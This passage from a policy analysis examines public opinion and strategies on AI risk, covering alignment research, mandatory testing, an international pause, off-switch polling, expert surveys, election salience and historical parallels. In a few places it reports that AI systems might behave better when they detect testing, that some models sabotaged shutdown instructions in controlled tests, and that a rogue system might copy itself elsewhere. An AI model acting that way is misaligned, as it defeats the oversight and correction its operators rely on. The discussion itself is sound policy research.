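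The risk has to be specific enough for people to judge whether a measure would reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology test. Anyone who proposes a safeguard can then say how much of that 1.2-percentage-point increase it would remove.

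How the action would lower the risk is usually the hardest part, because several things have to go right in turn. Suppose a strategy has five steps, and a supporter gives each an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all five work is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Although the supporter thinks each step will probably work, they should still expect the strategy to fail. It could be worth trying anyway. If success would halve a 10% risk, the strategy lowers the risk by about 1.6 points on average, which is a lot if it takes few resources. Critics can misuse this kind of step-by-step calculation, because any plan looks hopeless when split into enough steps, and many plans do some good even when one step fails.

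### Three strategies in detail

Alignment research, mandatory testing and an international pause differ in every part listed in the table. The table leaves out how each would work because that takes longer to explain.

| Part of the belief | Alignment research | Mandatory testing before release | Internationally agreed pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A system pursues aims its developers did not intend | People misuse a system, or it behaves dangerously after release | Companies build systems that nobody can control |
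| Who acts | Researchers, and the companies that use their methods | A regulator or independent testers | Governments of all countries that could build such systems |
| Action | Find ways to shape and check a system's aims | Test each system and block its release if it fails | Stop building more powerful systems, and check that others have stopped |
| Main cost | Money and skilled people | Later releases and more government power over companies | Years without the benefits of better AI |
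| Alternative | Building the same systems with less understanding of them | Companies deciding for themselves what is safe | Continued development under national rules |

A supporter of alignment research has to believe that researchers can find methods that work, that the methods will still work on systems more capable than the people checking them, that the methods will be ready in time, and that companies will use them. The second claim is the most doubtful. A teacher may miss an error in a proof that is beyond her, and people checking a more capable system could have the same problem. Nobody can be certain that a method works on a system smarter than its developers until someone builds one, and by then a failure could be disastrous. Supporters can reply that researchers will test their methods on gradually stronger systems, which helps as long as a small increase in ability doesn't cause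 a sudden change in behavior.

Companies may also ignore methods that work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that its contributors largely agree on what to study, but warns that better tools alone do little to get anyone to adopt good practices. The reason is partly commercial. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large.

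Mandatory testing avoids this problem by binding every company in the country. Its supporters have to believe that tests would reveal the danger, that the regulator would act on the results, and that no serious harm would happen before the test. The first belief is open to doubt because, although a failed test can show that a system is dangerous, testers can also miss a danger and pass the system. The AI Policy Institute compared formal review of AI to the review of new drugs, but an AI system, unlike a drug, might recognize that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

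This objection matters less for some risks than for others, because it is easier to find out whether a system can help someone build a weapon than what it would do if nobody were watching. The question about government testing in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks, but not loss of control. The 59% who supported testing were therefore backing it for the dangers it is probably best at finding.

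The institute gave voters arguments for and against government testing and formal review, but the arguments against were all about side effects, such as red tape, slower innovation and too much government influence. Voters did not hear that the tests might miss the danger. Their answers therefore show how they weigh safety against those side effects if testing works, but tell us very little about whether they think it would.

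Of the safety strategies, an international pause depends on the most people keeping their promises. Its supporters have to believe that every important country would join, that inspectors could catch cheating, that the penalties would deter it, and that researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer. Because of that last belief, many of them must also believe that alignment research could succeed, at least with enough time. They also need some idea of when the pause should end.

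If only careful countries halted AI development, careless ones could catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that halting the race would require all relevant companies and governments to take part. It cites Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI and has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Supporters can answer that training the most powerful systems takes enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, but this argument gets weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

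The public also has little trust in the two countries that matter most to a pause. Stanford HAI reports that across 25 countries in 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China. Only 55% of American voters supported even shared safety standards with other countries, the lowest support for any of the 15 measures the AI Policy Institute compared. In this case voters did hear a reason to doubt that the policy would work, which was that China might carry on without restrictions. That may have lowered support, but some people may just dislike international agreements.

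### What the off-switch question leaves out

In June 2026, 86% of likely voters agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 6% disagreed. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that its question "did not specify a mechanism" and describes three kinds of control that researchers discuss. Governments could control access to the specialized chips that AI needs, for example through licenses. A company could cut off its customers' access to a system or restrict what the system can do. Someone could also cut the power or network connection to a data center.

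These measures involve different people and protect against different things. Cutting off a customer would stop a criminal from using a company's system to write malicious software, but it wouldn't affect a stolen copy running elsewhere. Cutting the power might stop a system that was acting against its operators, if they noticed in time and it had not already copied itself to other computers.

The question therefore supplies only one of the six parts, the action, and even that is vague. It does not specify which emergency the switch is for, who could press it, or what would happen to hospitals and businesses that depended on the system. It also gives no alternative, although companies can already shut down their own servers. The hardest part is making a switch that works, and the word "guaranteed" assumes that this has been done. The institute notes that some advanced models have sabotaged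 shutdown instructions in controlled tests.

Two voters could agree with the statement for opposite reasons. One might think AI is easy to turn off and want a simple safety rule requiring companies to keep it that way. The other might think nobody knows how to build a reliable off switch and want something close to a pause until somebody does.

The institute's question about losing control has a different flaw, because it combines a belief about risk with a policy preference. The institute asked people to agree or disagree that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. The 84% who agreed had to accept both claims, and people who held only one of these views had no way to say so.

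### Whom people trust to act

Most Americans distrust both the companies that build AI and the government that would regulate them. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. In May, CBS News (2026) reported that two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to make sure AI is used appropriately. Republicans were divided, but majorities of Democrats and independents took this view.

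Someone who thinks the government could run good tests but won't has a reason to campaign for a testing law, while someone who thinks it is incapable has a reason to expect little from the law even if it passes. Fox News (2026) asked about the government's ability, and 63% of registered voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023.

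People are also unsure which level of government should regulate AI. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to, while 33% were not sure. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 42% were not sure. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, says in a memo that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one. The two results may not conflict, because a person can think AI needs national rules and still trust their own state more.

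Even the apparent popularity of self-regulation depends on how a pollster lists the options. Balara reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, the technology industry was the most common choice to oversee AI, at 28%. But the poll split government into three options: the states (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). Together they drew 61%, almost the same as the 62% who preferred government-led to company-led safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

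Scientists rank highly when they are among the options for who should decide on the development of advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), adults' top choices were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth. But scientific organizations can't block a release unless a government gives them the power, so people who prefer them still have to rely on a government.

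Distrust may also be reason enough to support a policy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards, so at least 60% must have both wanted the standards and distrusted the companies' leaders. They may not have judged whether the standards would work.

### How much experts know about AI safety

Many AI experts know little about the research on AI's possible dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who worked in AI or were studying it at graduate level. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship program in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, so people with strong views about the subject may be overrepresented.

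Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well (%) | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI to reliably pursue human values and interests | 47 | 33 |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling AI as it becomes more capable than people | 23 | 58 |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different goals tend to share some sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 21 | 63 |
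| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8 | 77 |

The 21% figure in Field's abstract for how many had heard of instrumental convergence is too low, since another 16% knew a little about it and others had at least heard the term. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

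Experts who knew less about these ideas were less worried, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The difference was bigger for the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest and 35% overall.

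The safety researchers probably account for some of that gap, because they know the terms and chose their work partly out of concern. About 26 people knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of them agreed, then about four of the other 16 did, or 25%. That is still below 41%, but the group is too small to draw much from.

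Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The reverse could also be true, since people who find the basic argument unconvincing have little reason to read more. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence against Field's explanation, because one short passage can teach people only a little about the research and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

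### Experts compared with the public

In 2024, AI experts were far less worried than the public but had almost as little faith in companies and the government. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 adults from Pew's panel with 1,013 experts, all authors or presenters from 21 AI conferences. The experts' answers represent only those who replied. The table uses figures from a companion chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

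| Answer, 2024 | Experts (%) | US adults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15 | 51 |
| More excited than concerned | 47 | 11 |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25 | 56 |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53 | 62 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55 | 59 |

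Experts at universities were more likely to lack confidence in the companies (60%) than those employed in the private sector (39%). People in industry may know more about how careful their companies are, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers.

These answers are two years old, and newer comparisons cover forecasts rather than feelings. Stanford HAI describes a panel study in which the public's predictions about AI's abilities matched the experts' in 9% of cases. When they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. So the public's greater worry doesn't seem to come from expecting more powerful AI than experts do.

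More recent data on experts alone suggest that many see serious risks. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, and the experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no extra precautions. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the bar was much lower than extinction.

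### Worry without a strategy, and a strategy without worry

Experts can agree that AI is dangerous without agreeing on what to do about it. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts for estimates assuming that organizations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities fell from about 22% to 12%, and the experts rated all 24 risks as less severe. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of these efforts short, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. Like the voters who wanted an off switch, the experts thought something would help without having to say what.

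The experts also disagreed about which risk was most worrying. Each could name three top concerns, and the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists. Someone worried mainly about cyberattacks and someone worried mainly about concentrated power would probably want different measures.

People who work on AI safety are divided too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with safety researchers about their movement's mistakes. Some said that calling for a pause had been unhelpful, while others said the movement had a history of ignoring policy. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a participant summarizes a poll on a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. Of the 39 votes, 26% were for pausing now in some form, 21% for pausing if a particular event or threshold was reached, 31% for other regulation, and 13% for never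 building AI with general human-level abilities. The group is tiny and self-selected, but its members disagree about the remedy even though they share a worry and an online community.

Some of the disagreement comes from different expectations of governments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk. But some expected smaller disasters to push governments to adopt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A person who expects this has less reason to want a pause now, even if they are just as sure that AI is dangerous.

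People can also support a measure without being especially worried. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters aged 18 to 34 wanted an off switch but only 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 33% wanted the switch without being mainly concerned. In Pew's 2024 survey, 56% of experts were more worried that regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far, but only 15% were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 41% held that view without being mainly concerned. These people may think that good rules are an easy precaution, or that a serious accident would turn the public against a technology they like.

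## Why widespread worry seldom makes AI a leading issue

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, but hardly any of them name it when pollsters ask about the country's biggest problem. Issue salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to their other concerns. Rising prices can therefore make AI less salient even if people are just as worried about it as before.

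*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues from earlier political research that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. A politician who ignores the 86% of adults who want independent safety standards loses few votes if almost none of those adults base their vote on AI.

### How pollsters measure salience

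Open questions are the strictest common test of whether an issue is a leading concern, because people mention only what is already on their minds. Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The closest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In Gallup (2026), this category reached 1% in April and rounded to zero in every other month from January to July. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership, and another 28% named an economic problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows the economic share at 38% in August and 31% in September.

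Gallup may count some worries about AI under other issues, such as recording "AI is taking our jobs" as unemployment. But no more than 3% of respondents named unemployment in any month from January to July, so that category can't include many people worried about AI.

AI ranks low whether people can name several issues or only one. AP-NORC (2025) let 1,146 adults name up to five problems for the government to work on, and AI was not among the ten most common answers. In July 2026, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress talk about. Economic issues were the most common answer, at 29%, and fewer than 4% named AI.

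Open-ended questions can make an issue look less important than it is. Only 4% of Americans named health care as the top problem in Gallup's July survey, but 69% counted it among the most important issues for their vote in an October poll that asked about it directly. Asking directly can make an issue look more important than it is, because people can call ten issues very important without choosing between them. A stricter method is to limit people to their top one or two issues.

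Researchers can also look at behavior, such as voting, donating or protesting. These actions take time or money, so they are harder to fake than a survey answer. But they also depend on opportunity, since nobody can vote on AI unless it is on the ballot or the candidates disagree about it.

### Expecting extinction without making AI a priority

The widest gap between fear of AI and its priority as an issue appears in The Argument magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Jain reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue.

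About one in 14 voters who thought extinction likely also ranked AI in their top two (about 2% of all voters), compared with about one in 18 of the other 73%. Rounding makes both fractions uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether people gave AI priority.

Someone with only two choices may pick prices and health care and still care a great deal about AI, so the poll doesn't support the magazine's headline that these voters "don't care".

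### The midterm elections of November 2026

During 2026, data centers became an election issue, though AI in general did not become a leading one. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staffers in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI or data centers would be among voters' three most important issues. By August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that candidates in both parties were racing to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted. An NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on ads mentioning data centers.

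Later polls do not fully support the title of Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives results from two October polls, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports on exit polls. Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) adds a figure from the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

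| Poll, 2026 | What it measured | AI or data centers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Top two issues | AI: 6% | – |
| Gallup, July | Most important problem, in people's own words | Technology: under 0.5% | Economic problems: 28% |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues for their vote | AI: 35% | Economy: 85% |
| Gallup, October | Extremely important to their vote | Data center construction: 30% | Situation in Iran: 47% |
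| CBS News exit polls, November | A major factor in their vote | Data centers: over half | – |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI: 1% | – |

The results range from under 0.5% to over half mainly because the questions differ. A voter could truthfully tell CBS News that data centers were a major factor and tell Cygnal that prices drove her vote. Mills gives no sample size or exact wording for Cygnal's figure, so it deserves less weight than the others. But it fits PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), in which about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for everything else.

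Voters were much more decisive when they could vote on data centers directly. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

A ballot measure can succeed even when voters don't consider the issue a priority, because they don't have to weigh it against anything else. They can choose a candidate for her views on prices and reject a data center on the same ballot. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The 41 contests are not a representative sample of the country, though, since they took place where somebody cared enough to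 put the question on the ballot.

AI is a low priority outside the United States too. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found that across 107 countries, people were most concerned about their nation's economy.

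### Why worried people put other issues first

Jain and his colleagues think the danger of AI seems theoretical to people until they see AI affect their own lives. Psychologists call this psychological distance. A harm feels less real if it is far in the future, would happen to strangers, or might not happen at all. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Opposition to data centers also fits this explanation, since people can see the buildings.

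Some people already fear AI's effects on their own lives, so distance can't be the whole explanation. About four in ten American workers worry about losing their own job or hours to AI, yet they don't make it a leading issue. Focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest why. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

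Another theory is that people have a limited pool of worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed the idea in 1991, and researchers have since applied it mostly to climate change. Tests have given it little support. When COVID-19 reached Britain, Darrick Evensen and colleagues found that concern about climate change held steady, although the theory predicts that fear of a new disease would reduce it. In experiments on AI, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that reading about extinction reduces concern about present harms.

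People seem to prioritize only a limited number of issues at once. Between February and April 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that war in the Middle East was the top problem rose from under 0.5% to 8%, while the share naming immigration fell from 20% to 11%. People gave about 1.3 answers each in both months, so new answers must have replaced old ones, although immigration may have faded for other reasons. Pew's measure of concern about AI was two points higher in June 2026 than a year earlier. A war can apparently push other issues down people's lists without making them less worried about AI.

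The cost of living is the most obvious issue competing with AI for voters' attention. People pay for groceries every week, while the worst harms from AI are still predictions. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war topped Gallup's list.

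This is probably the best explanation for AI's low rank, but it comes close to restating that other issues rank higher. To explain more than that, it should predict that AI rises when economic worry eases. Gallup's data provide a small test. The share of respondents naming an economic problem was 25% in February and 37% in May, and technology rounded to zero both times. Immigration was unusually prominent in February, so lower economic worry may just have left room for another established issue.

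A sense of powerlessness may also keep people from acting. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a webinar covered by Mills that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". He said they were angry that the world seemed to be moving faster and slipping out of their control. This is one adviser's impression of the public mood. Tran (2025) argues in *The Age of AI Anxiety* that such anxiety leads to paralysis if nobody channels it, but offers no data on whether anxious people do less.

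Powerlessness explains inaction better than it explains why AI ranks low as an issue. Most people can't do anything about inflation either, yet it ranks near the top of lists of public concerns. The local votes on data centers fit the theory, because residents acted when they had a simple way to stop something. But data centers are also nearby and may raise electricity bills, so their unpopularity could equally support the theories about distance and cost.

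Some people who called extinction likely may never have firmly believed it. If their answer was a passing guess, that would explain why they were hardly more likely than others to choose AI as a top issue. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, thinks the public is still forming its opinions about AI. If so, AI could quickly become more important to voters. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022.

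### Concrete harms or extinction

Campaigners disagree about which dangers to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues think AI could cause human extinction, but they advise against leading with it and recommend talking about jobs, children and relationships. They expect public demand for action on these subjects to help bring about rules that also reduce larger risks. Two of the group work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilize the public on AI.

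There are three proposed psychological reasons why worry about AI seldom makes it a leading issue. Under terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage more with information they can relate to themselves. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

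The argument that reminders of death put people off is the weakest. Many Labs 4, a project that repeated a classic terror management experiment in many laboratories, failed to reproduce the original result. The success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also counts against the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That supports their point about personal experience, but the film should still have failed if reminders of death put people off.

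Their evidence from internet searches is more suggestive. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite several famous warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news outlets reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data can't show what people wanted regulators to do, or whether their interest lasted.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore came up about

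15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3

times per person. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best and seldom as the worst.

Jobs was the highest-scoring theme on average, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children scored similarly, which suggests that this theme works regardless of wording.

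Scores for other themes depended more on wording. One message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the mental health average. Each theme had only three messages, so one or two poor ones could also have lowered the score for existential risk. The scores are relative, so some theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. The test measured how compelling people found the messages and didn't require anyone to act on them, such as by signing a petition or calling a representative.

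One argument for speaking plainly about extinction is that campaigns about layoffs or children may win retraining programs or age limits for chatbots, but these measures would not stop a company from building a system that nobody can control. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether people who respond to a message about jobs go on to support rules to prevent extinction. At the webinar, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said he understood the idea of starting with children but thought AI was moving too fast for a gradual approach.

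Campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk about jobs also risk seeming dishonest, because people who notice may wonder what else they are leaving out. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, argued in a 2025 essay that listeners take a warning more seriously when the speaker states it without embarrassment. Experiments and the Harvard talk show that warnings of extinction can change what people believe.

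However, a message can change people's beliefs about AI without changing their priorities. The warnings of September 2026 reached an enormous audience, but in the Cygnal poll that Mills describes, only 1% of voters said after the November election that AI had driven their vote. The evidence so far suggests that concrete messages are better at getting attention, but it doesn't show which kind of message is more likely to produce a policy that reduces the risk of extinction.

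### What campaigners have asked for

Campaigners have asked for different things. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models. Tran notes that governments responded with summits and statements but few enforceable rules. People worried about catastrophe have since proposed licenses for advanced models, audits before release and international safety standards. Tran adds a demand, aimed at corporate power, that the law separate ownership of chips, cloud computing and AI models.

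Campaigners have found it easier to unite against a proposal than to agree on what would make AI safer. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, helped mobilize opposition to it. Tran sees the proposal's defeat as the start of an "unlikely coalition" that could include left-wing Democrats and right-wing populists. But Senator Bernie Sanders wants a tax on automation, while Senator Josh Hawley wants audits of algorithms and copyright protection for artists.

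Even on jobs, where public worry is widespread, campaigners have not agreed on a remedy. When the webinar's moderator asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, Mamo said he did not think there was a robust set of answers yet. He suggested retraining and rules on AI-related layoffs, but admitted it would be hard to tell which layoffs AI had caused.

Some groups have gone to court instead. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Litigation suits an issue that few voters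 put first, because it needs only a few plaintiffs and a willing judge. This lawsuit also seeks something close to a halt, which most Americans reject when they can choose a milder restriction.

The industry has also organized. Mills reports that in August 2025 a political network called Leading the Future announced that it had roughly $100 million behind it. Its backers include Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, and technology investors from Silicon Valley. The network's affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties, and such money matters most when few voters are paying attention.

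There is little good evidence on how many worried people have joined or donated to a campaign. Protesters across the country demonstrated against data centers on July 18, 2026, but the protests can't show what share of worried people took part. Campaigns and outside groups paid for the $45 million in advertising, so it reflects what they thought would win votes.

Trippenbach and colleagues come closest to identifying likely activists. They estimate that the five countries they studied have 20.2 million "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI heavily, worry about its risks, and join protests much more often than the average citizen. But these people have protested about many different issues. A better survey would ask worried people whether they had given money, signed a petition or attended a protest about AI in the past year, and what they wanted to achieve.

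## What earlier fears of technology led to

Past fears of technology have sometimes led to new laws, but the number of people who shared a fear was a poor guide to whether it would lead to change. In the United States, fear of automation around 1960 led to a national commission, and fear of nuclear war in the early 1980s led to a very popular campaign that did not achieve its demands. In Europe, opposition to genetically modified (GM) food stopped new approvals for more than five years. Worry about climate change has lasted for decades but has led to much less action than most worried people say they want.

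### Automation and the commission of 1966

The American economy was in recession from April 1960 to February 1961. Unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, and many people blamed new machines, as the blog Conversable Economist (2014) recounts. *Time* magazine published an article called "The Automation Jobless". The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes a 1963 picture in *Life* that shows the Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace.

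It is unclear how many workers themselves felt threatened. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian McGee describes a growing "automation panic" among the press and the public. But Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites a 1965 Harris poll in which only 8% of Americans felt threatened by automation at work, and more than three in four said it would make no difference. The poll came late, when unemployment had been falling for some time, and the question covered only people's own jobs. Still, the result suggests that alarm was greater in magazines and Congress than in workplaces.

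People who wanted the government to act disagreed about what it should do. The American Interest (2020) describes two camps. "Expansionists" blamed unemployment on weak demand for goods and services, and "structuralists" blamed it mainly on automation. The main union federation, the AFL-CIO, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay. Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, had little enthusiasm for that and instead pushed for a guaranteed annual wage, and later for job training and aid to distressed towns. In 1964, a group of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson asking for a guaranteed national income. A reply on Johnson's behalf, which appears with the Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution* (1964), cited his war on poverty and his request for a commission on technological change.

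All sides could accept a commission, but the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a hearing that July, contains four different proposals for one. Senator Jacob Javits wanted 25 members to study how to help displaced workers. Senator Philip Hart's first bill proposed 14 members to study how new technology could meet community needs. The final law required the commission to do both within about a year. Unemployment, the problem behind the commission, was already falling by the time President Johnson signed the law in August 1964. The economist Mitchell (2024) quotes Johnson as saying at the signing that it was below 5%.

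The commission reported in February 1966. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) rejected the idea that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. It reasoned that unemployment falls only if

growth in output > growth in output per hour + growth in the labor force − decline in average hours worked.

Output per hour had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% before, so machines and better methods were saving more labor. But output growth had slowed, from 5.2% a year between 1947 and 1953 to 2.4% between 1953 and 1960. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960, output grew by more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% while technology kept improving. The commission accepted that particular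 people had lost their jobs to machines, but concluded that demand determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

The commission's recommendations included government jobs for people who could not find other work, a minimum income for families, 14 years of free education, and a national computer system to match workers with vacancies. Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency, while two business executives on the commission thought it gave technology too little credit.

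The debate then ended "almost in an instant", according to The American Interest. The Vietnam War helped push unemployment down to 3.4%, and public attention shifted to the war and civil rights. Public worry had led to an official inquiry, but little pressure remained to carry out its recommendations. President Richard Nixon proposed a minimum family income in 1969, but the proposal failed in the Senate, and Congress never guaranteed a job to everyone who wanted one.

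### The nuclear freeze

Fear of nuclear weapons had also faded earlier, in the United States between 1963 and 1980, as Boyer (1984) describes in *From Activism to Apathy*. A 1963 treaty had moved American, Soviet and British nuclear tests underground. This removed the most noticeable grievance, radioactive fallout, while the arsenals kept growing.

Fear of nuclear war returned when relations with the Soviet Union broke down. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the US Senate shelved an arms treaty, and the Reagan administration expanded the nuclear arsenal. In *Public mood*, a 1984 article based on opinion surveys, Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported that Americans now thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. They also found people's views contradictory, since most opposed communism but did not want to confront the Soviets.

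In 1980, the defense researcher Randall Forsberg turned this fear into a specific demand for a freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand the proposal without knowing about missile ranges, and it was short enough to fit on a ballot. Local groups, churches and town meetings took it up, and a national office coordinated them. In June 1982, up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on them.

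Polls usually found that about seven in ten Americans supported a freeze, but that support was conditional. In a *New York Times*/CBS News poll from May 1982, it fell to about three in ten if a freeze would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger, and lower still if either side could cheat without being caught. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* found a "mood of security-consciousness" and a public that wanted the United States to play a more important role in the world. Many people seem to have wanted protection from both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, and they backed the freeze as long as it offered both.

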